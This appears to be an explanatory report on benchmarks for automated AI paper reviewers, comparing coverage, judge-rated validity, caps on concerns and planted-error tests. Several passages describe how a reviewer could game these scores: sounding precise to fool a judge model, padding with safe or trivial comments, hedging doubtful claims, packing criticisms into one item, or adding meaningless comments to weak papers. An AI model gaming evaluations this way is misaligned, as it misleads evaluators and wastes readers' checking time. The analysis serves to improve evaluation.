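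### Scoring coverage and validity together

The expert study in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* came with a benchmark, PeerReview Bench, which uses 78 of the study's 82 papers. It gives a reviewer two scores on each paper and averages them over all papers:

coverage = fully positive human concerns that the reviewer also raised ÷ all fully positive human concerns

validity = the reviewer's concerns that a judge model rates fully positive ÷ all the reviewer's concerns

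As in the expert study, a concern counts as fully positive if it is correct, highly significant and supported by enough evidence. A reviewer therefore gets no credit for repeating a human's mistake or quibble, and an unmatched concern earns credit if the judge accepts it. The reference lists average ten human concerns per paper. Kim and colleagues deliberately kept duplicates, so a problem that two people raised counts twice.

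They tested twelve models with a limit of five concerns per paper. The table shows five of them, and the experts' ratings for the three models also in the expert study.

| Model | Concerns per paper | Validity, judge model | Validity, experts | Coverage | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.6 | 93.8% | – | 26.6% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.1 | 88.9% | 60.0% | 32.3% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.4 | 75.5% | 53.1% | 38.4% | 50.9% |
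| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 4.2 | 53.4% | 50.2% | 37.7% | 44.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.3 | 59.6% | – | 13.9% | 22.6% |

Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro score almost the same on coverage, but the judge rejected a quarter of Claude's concerns and nearly half of Gemini's. Combining coverage and precision into F1 still hides some of the over-generation. Gemini 3.0 Pro has a higher F1 than GPT-5.4, although the judge rejected about two of its concerns per paper and only 0.2 of GPT-5.4's. Someone who has to check every concern might reasonably prefer GPT-5.4.

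The judge is the weak point. It ranked the three models in the same order as the experts did, but it scored GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 more than 20 points higher than the experts had. GPT-5.2's lead over Gemini 3.0 Pro grew from about ten points in the experts' ratings to 36 in the judge's. Kim and colleagues advise caution when the reviewer and the judge come from the same model family. This may apply to GPT-5.4's 93.8%, since GPT-5.4 was one of the models they used as a judge. But a shared family can't fully explain the higher scores, because at least one of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 must have had a judge from another family.

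A reviewer trained to score well with such a judge could learn to sound precise. In one case, an AI reviewer claimed that a paper's method was mathematically impossible, citing a real problem in the statistics of relative abundances. GPT-5.4, acting as the judge, accepted the claim, but both experts rejected it because the method dealt with that problem. Repeating a safe criticism would also raise a reviewer's validity score without lowering its coverage.

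### Capping the list

A cap on the number of concerns limits over-generation more directly, because the reviewer can't add more once its list is full. But it also limits coverage. If a paper has ten human concerns and each machine concern matches only one, a list of five can cover at most half of them.

Kim and colleagues also tested a cap of fifteen by comparing their own public tool, CMU Paper Reviewer, with two public platforms that have no cap. The last column is the length of the list multiplied by the share of concerns that the judge rejected.

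| System | Cap | Concerns per paper | Validity | Coverage | Rejected concerns per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMU Paper Reviewer, GPT-5.4 | 5 | 3.6 | 93.8% | 26.6% | 0.2 |
| CMU Paper Reviewer, GPT-5.4 | 15 | 7.4 | 95.5% | 42.3% | 0.3 |
| CMU Paper Reviewer, Claude Opus 4.7 | 5 | 4.7 | 71.5% | 39.0% | 1.3 |
| Stanford Agentic Reviewer | none | 11.1 | 59.8% | 45.4% | 4.4 |
| OpenAIReview, Claude Opus 4.7 | none | 18.6 | 57.6% | 41.0% | 7.9 |

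With the higher cap, GPT-5.4 covered 16 percentage points more of the human concerns, and its validity rose slightly. These figures imply that the judge accepted about 97% of the additional concerns. A longer list therefore isn't necessarily less precise, and GPT-5.4 evidently had more good concerns than the lower cap let it list.

GPT-5.4 averaged 3.6 concerns with a cap of five and twice as many with a cap of fifteen. Its average was below the lower cap, so that cap didn't simply cut the list off. The model seems to have used the cap as a guide to how selective to be. A capped benchmark therefore partly measures how a model responds to the cap.

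The two systems built on Claude Opus 4.7 show the opposite result. OpenAIReview wrote four times as many concerns as the capped tool, but its coverage was only two points higher and its validity was 14 points lower. The systems differ in their instructions, so length may not be the only cause. Kim and colleagues tried the higher cap on only one model, so we don't know how long GPT-5.4's list could get before its validity fell.

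The best-scoring system comes from the same team as the benchmark, and its format suits the benchmark. It supports each concern with quotations, and the judge checks whether the evidence is sufficient. A correct one-line criticism from another platform could fail that check. The gain in coverage is more reliable than the 95% validity, because the list of human concerns comes from expert ratings, not the judge.

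A system can also get around a cap by packing several criticisms into one item. The scorer can prevent this by splitting the items before counting them, as Fichtl and colleagues did.

### Planting known errors

Human reviews are incomplete, but researchers who insert errors themselves know exactly what a reviewer should find. Nguyen and colleagues did this with 74 papers from eight subject areas, including computational complexity, econometrics and genomics:

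1. A program searches the paper's source for equations, theorems, proofs and paragraphs that could contain an error.
2. A language model rewrites some of them to make them wrong. For example, it might change a statement that a lower prediction error is better into one that a higher error is better.
3. A program discards edits that are malformed or overlap.
4. A second language model discards edits that look like typos or aren't really errors.
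5. The program inserts the remaining edits into the paper.

This produced 3,365 errors, with a median of 46 per paper. A reviewer gets credit for an error if one of its comments quotes the altered passage and a judge model classifies the explanation as identifying the error. The table shows results for the 24 papers on which Nguyen and colleagues also ran the most expensive models.

| System | Model | Planted errors found |
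|---|---|---|
| OpenAIReview | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% |
| Simple prompt | GPT-5.5 | 59.8% |
| OpenAIReview | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 55.8% |
| Simple prompt | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 31.0% |
| Reviewer3, a commercial service | undisclosed | 26.5% |
| 'coarse, a multi-agent system | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.7% |

OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 found 85% of the errors in experimental design or analysis, but only 47% of the small changes to formulas.

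Nguyen and colleagues say this test measures recall, not precision. If a reviewer criticises a passage the researchers didn't alter, the comment may identify a flaw that was already in the paper, or it may be wrong. Only an expert could tell, so the score ignores all such comments. Planted errors make a better reference list than human reviews do, but they leave automated reviewers with the same incentive to pad their reviews.

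They suggest that OpenAIReview's main advantage over a simple prompt is that it produces more comments, but they compare 19 per paper from OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 to 3.7 from the simple prompt with DeepSeek. In a separate test on weaker conference papers, GPT-5.5 averaged 22.2 comments with OpenAIReview and 7.3 with the simple prompt. If the ratio was similar on the altered papers, OpenAIReview needed about three times as many comments to find 12 percentage points more of the errors.

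The test also disadvantages selective reviewers, since a short list can't cover 46 errors. Nguyen and colleagues think this is why Reviewer3 and 'coarse did badly, because both aim to report only five to ten high-priority comments. This is plausible for Reviewer3, but 'coarse with DeepSeek averaged 19 comments on the weaker conference papers, so its low score probably has another cause.

The planted errors may not be typical. One of the researchers checked 40 of them and found that 33 were genuine, two were not errors and five were unclear. Language models may also tend to write errors that other language models easily notice. A system trained on this test could learn to spot altered sentences but remain poor at recognising a missing experiment or a weak contribution.

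### Checking for false alarms on clean copies

Running the reviewer on unaltered copies of the same papers provides some of the missing information about precision. Zubeldia and colleagues did this, and planted at most four errors in each altered copy, which makes the copies more like real papers. Their system, Skepthical, retrieves cited papers and checks calculations with software. It found 71% of the planted errors in astrophysics papers and 77% in machine-learning papers. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 61% in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning.

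OpenReviewer, a small model, found less than 3% of the errors in each field, even though it was trained on about 79,000 reviews from machine learning conferences. Learning to write like a human reviewer evidently doesn't ensure that a model can find errors.

The low false-positive rates on the clean copies call for some caution, because Zubeldia and colleagues assessed only clearly stated criticisms, excluding those that were tentative or open to interpretation. A reviewer could therefore lower its rate by hedging doubtful claims. It could also add correct but trivial remarks, which would make false ones a smaller share of the total.

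*To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker that reported 316 possible mistakes in 60 published papers. People confirmed that 263 were genuine but considered only 86 substantive. The checker's precision is therefore 83% for a reader who wants to know about every mistake, but 27% for one who wants only the substantive ones. The same checker found 60% of 90 planted mistakes.

### Comparing weak and strong papers

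Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether reviewers write more comments on weaker papers. They paired highly cited, highly rated or award-winning conference papers with rejected or poorly rated ones, and counted how often the weaker paper received more comments. A reviewer that commented at random would get 50%.

OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 reached 83% with 19 comments per paper, and DeepSeek with the simple prompt reached 80% with 3.7. The difference is well within the margin of error, so the longer lists gave little or no advantage. But this rule doesn't penalise padding. A reviewer could add ten worthless comments to every paper and keep the same score. It could even score perfectly by writing two meaningless comments on each weak paper and one on each strong paper.

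### Penalising false alarms and the failure by silence

A score can also penalise false alarms so heavily that reviewers do best by reporting very little. *SWE-Bench++* (Wang, Ramalho and colleagues, 2025) has an example of the kind of reviewer such a score would favour. It turns more than 11,000 pull requests into tasks for testing coding models, and uses automated reviewers to find tasks with unclear instructions or unsuitable tests. These reviewers give a verdict on each task rather than a list of concerns, but they can also raise false alarms or miss real problems.

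The study compared three automated reviewers with two experienced people. It reports only rates, but the rates are consistent with a set of 216 problematic tasks and 26 sound ones. The last two columns use those inferred counts.

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Problems missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.952 | 0.370 | 0.154 | 136 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.946 | 0.884 | 0.423 | 25 | 11 |
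| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.926 | 0.921 | 0.615 | 17 | 16 |
| Senior annotator | 0.964 | 0.991 | 0.308 | 2 | 8 |
| Lead annotator | 0.963 | 0.963 | 0.308 | 8 | 8 |

GPT-5 had the lowest false-positive rate, lower than either of the two people, but it missed 63% of the problems. It raised seven fewer false alarms than Gemini and missed 111 more problems, a worthwhile tradeoff only if a false alarm does about 16 times as much harm as a missed problem. The study doesn't establish why GPT-5 flagged so little, and nothing suggests that a penalty was the reason.

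Precision is almost useless for comparing these reviewers. Nearly 90% of the tasks had a problem, so a reviewer that flagged every task would have a precision of 0.89 and an F1 of 0.94, which is higher than the F1 of any of the three automated reviewers. Depending on the score used, the same data could therefore favour a reviewer that flags almost nothing or one that flags everything.

A reviewer can also fail by reporting nothing, the opposite of over-generation. It then raises no false alarms, but its precision is zero divided by zero, so its score depends on whether the benchmark treats an empty review as perfect, worthless or missing data.

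Filtering can also remove valid concerns along with bad ones. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.4 remove every concern it did not rate as fully positive, then used the experts' ratings to assess the concerns that remained. The table gives per-paper averages calculated from their results for 53 papers.

| Reviews | All concerns | Fully positive concerns | Share fully positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three AI reviewers | 12.7 | 7.5 | 59% |
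| Three AI reviewers, filtered | 9.4 | 5.9 | 63% |
| Three human reviewers | 25.8 | 11.2 | 43% |
| Three human reviewers, filtered | 11.8 | 6.5 | 55% |

Nearly half of the concerns the filter removed from AI reviews were fully positive. The share of good concerns rose by only four points, so the filter barely separated good AI concerns from bad ones. It worked better on human reviews, but still removed more than 40% of their good concerns. By contrast, EquiReview-R lost almost no coverage when it checked concerns against evidence in the paper.

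A reviewer may also find a problem and fail to mention it. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes an automated reviewer that keeps a log as it investigates a paper. In a test on 115 papers with one planted error each, it mentioned the error in 27% of its reviews, more than any other system tested. In some failures, it had recorded the error in its log but left it out of the review. More analysis wouldn't help in those cases, because the problem lies in deciding what to report.

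### What to report with a score

A single score can't distinguish all these cases. A sound evaluation of an automated reviewer would also report the following:

- **List length.** This should include the average, the spread between papers and how often the reviewer reports nothing. It should also state any cap, because GPT-5.4 wrote twice as much under a higher one.

- **Coverage at several lengths.** Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, created 713 test cases by planting errors in conference papers, and asked models for a ranked list of suspicious passages. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 15.7% of the errors with its first three passages and 19.8% with ten, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 12.6% and 21.5%. Gemini was ahead on the short list and Claude on the longer one, although the differences are small. GPT-5 found 19.2% with three passages and 39.1% with ten, so a reader who stopped after three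 would miss half of what it could find.

- **The quality of the ranking.** *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) uses average precision, which gives more credit when a correct criticism comes early. If only one item on the list is correct, the score is 1 divided by its position, or 0.2 for fifth place. But adding false items after the correct one costs nothing, so this measure can't replace the length of the list.

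- **Validity of unmatched concerns.** Experts should check a random sample, including concerns from the end of the list. With 100 concerns, the margin of error is about ten percentage points. If a model does the checking, the report should compare its verdicts with those of experts for each reviewer separately, since PeerReview Bench's judge was much more generous to some models than to others.

- **The matcher.** The report should name the model, define a match and give the error rates on pairs that people have labelled. Merely changing the model left Parsa and Rezaei with almost no matches.

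- **Reader cost.** The most useful figure is the time readers spend for each problem they decide to fix, which the net value of a comment also depends on. The expert study gives a rough idea of the time involved. Its scientists spent 469 hours on 2,960 concerns, some of which two people rated, or roughly seven to ten minutes per rating. At that rate, the eight or so rejected concerns in an average OpenAIReview report would take about an hour to check. The scientists' time included reading the papers, so authors would probably need less.
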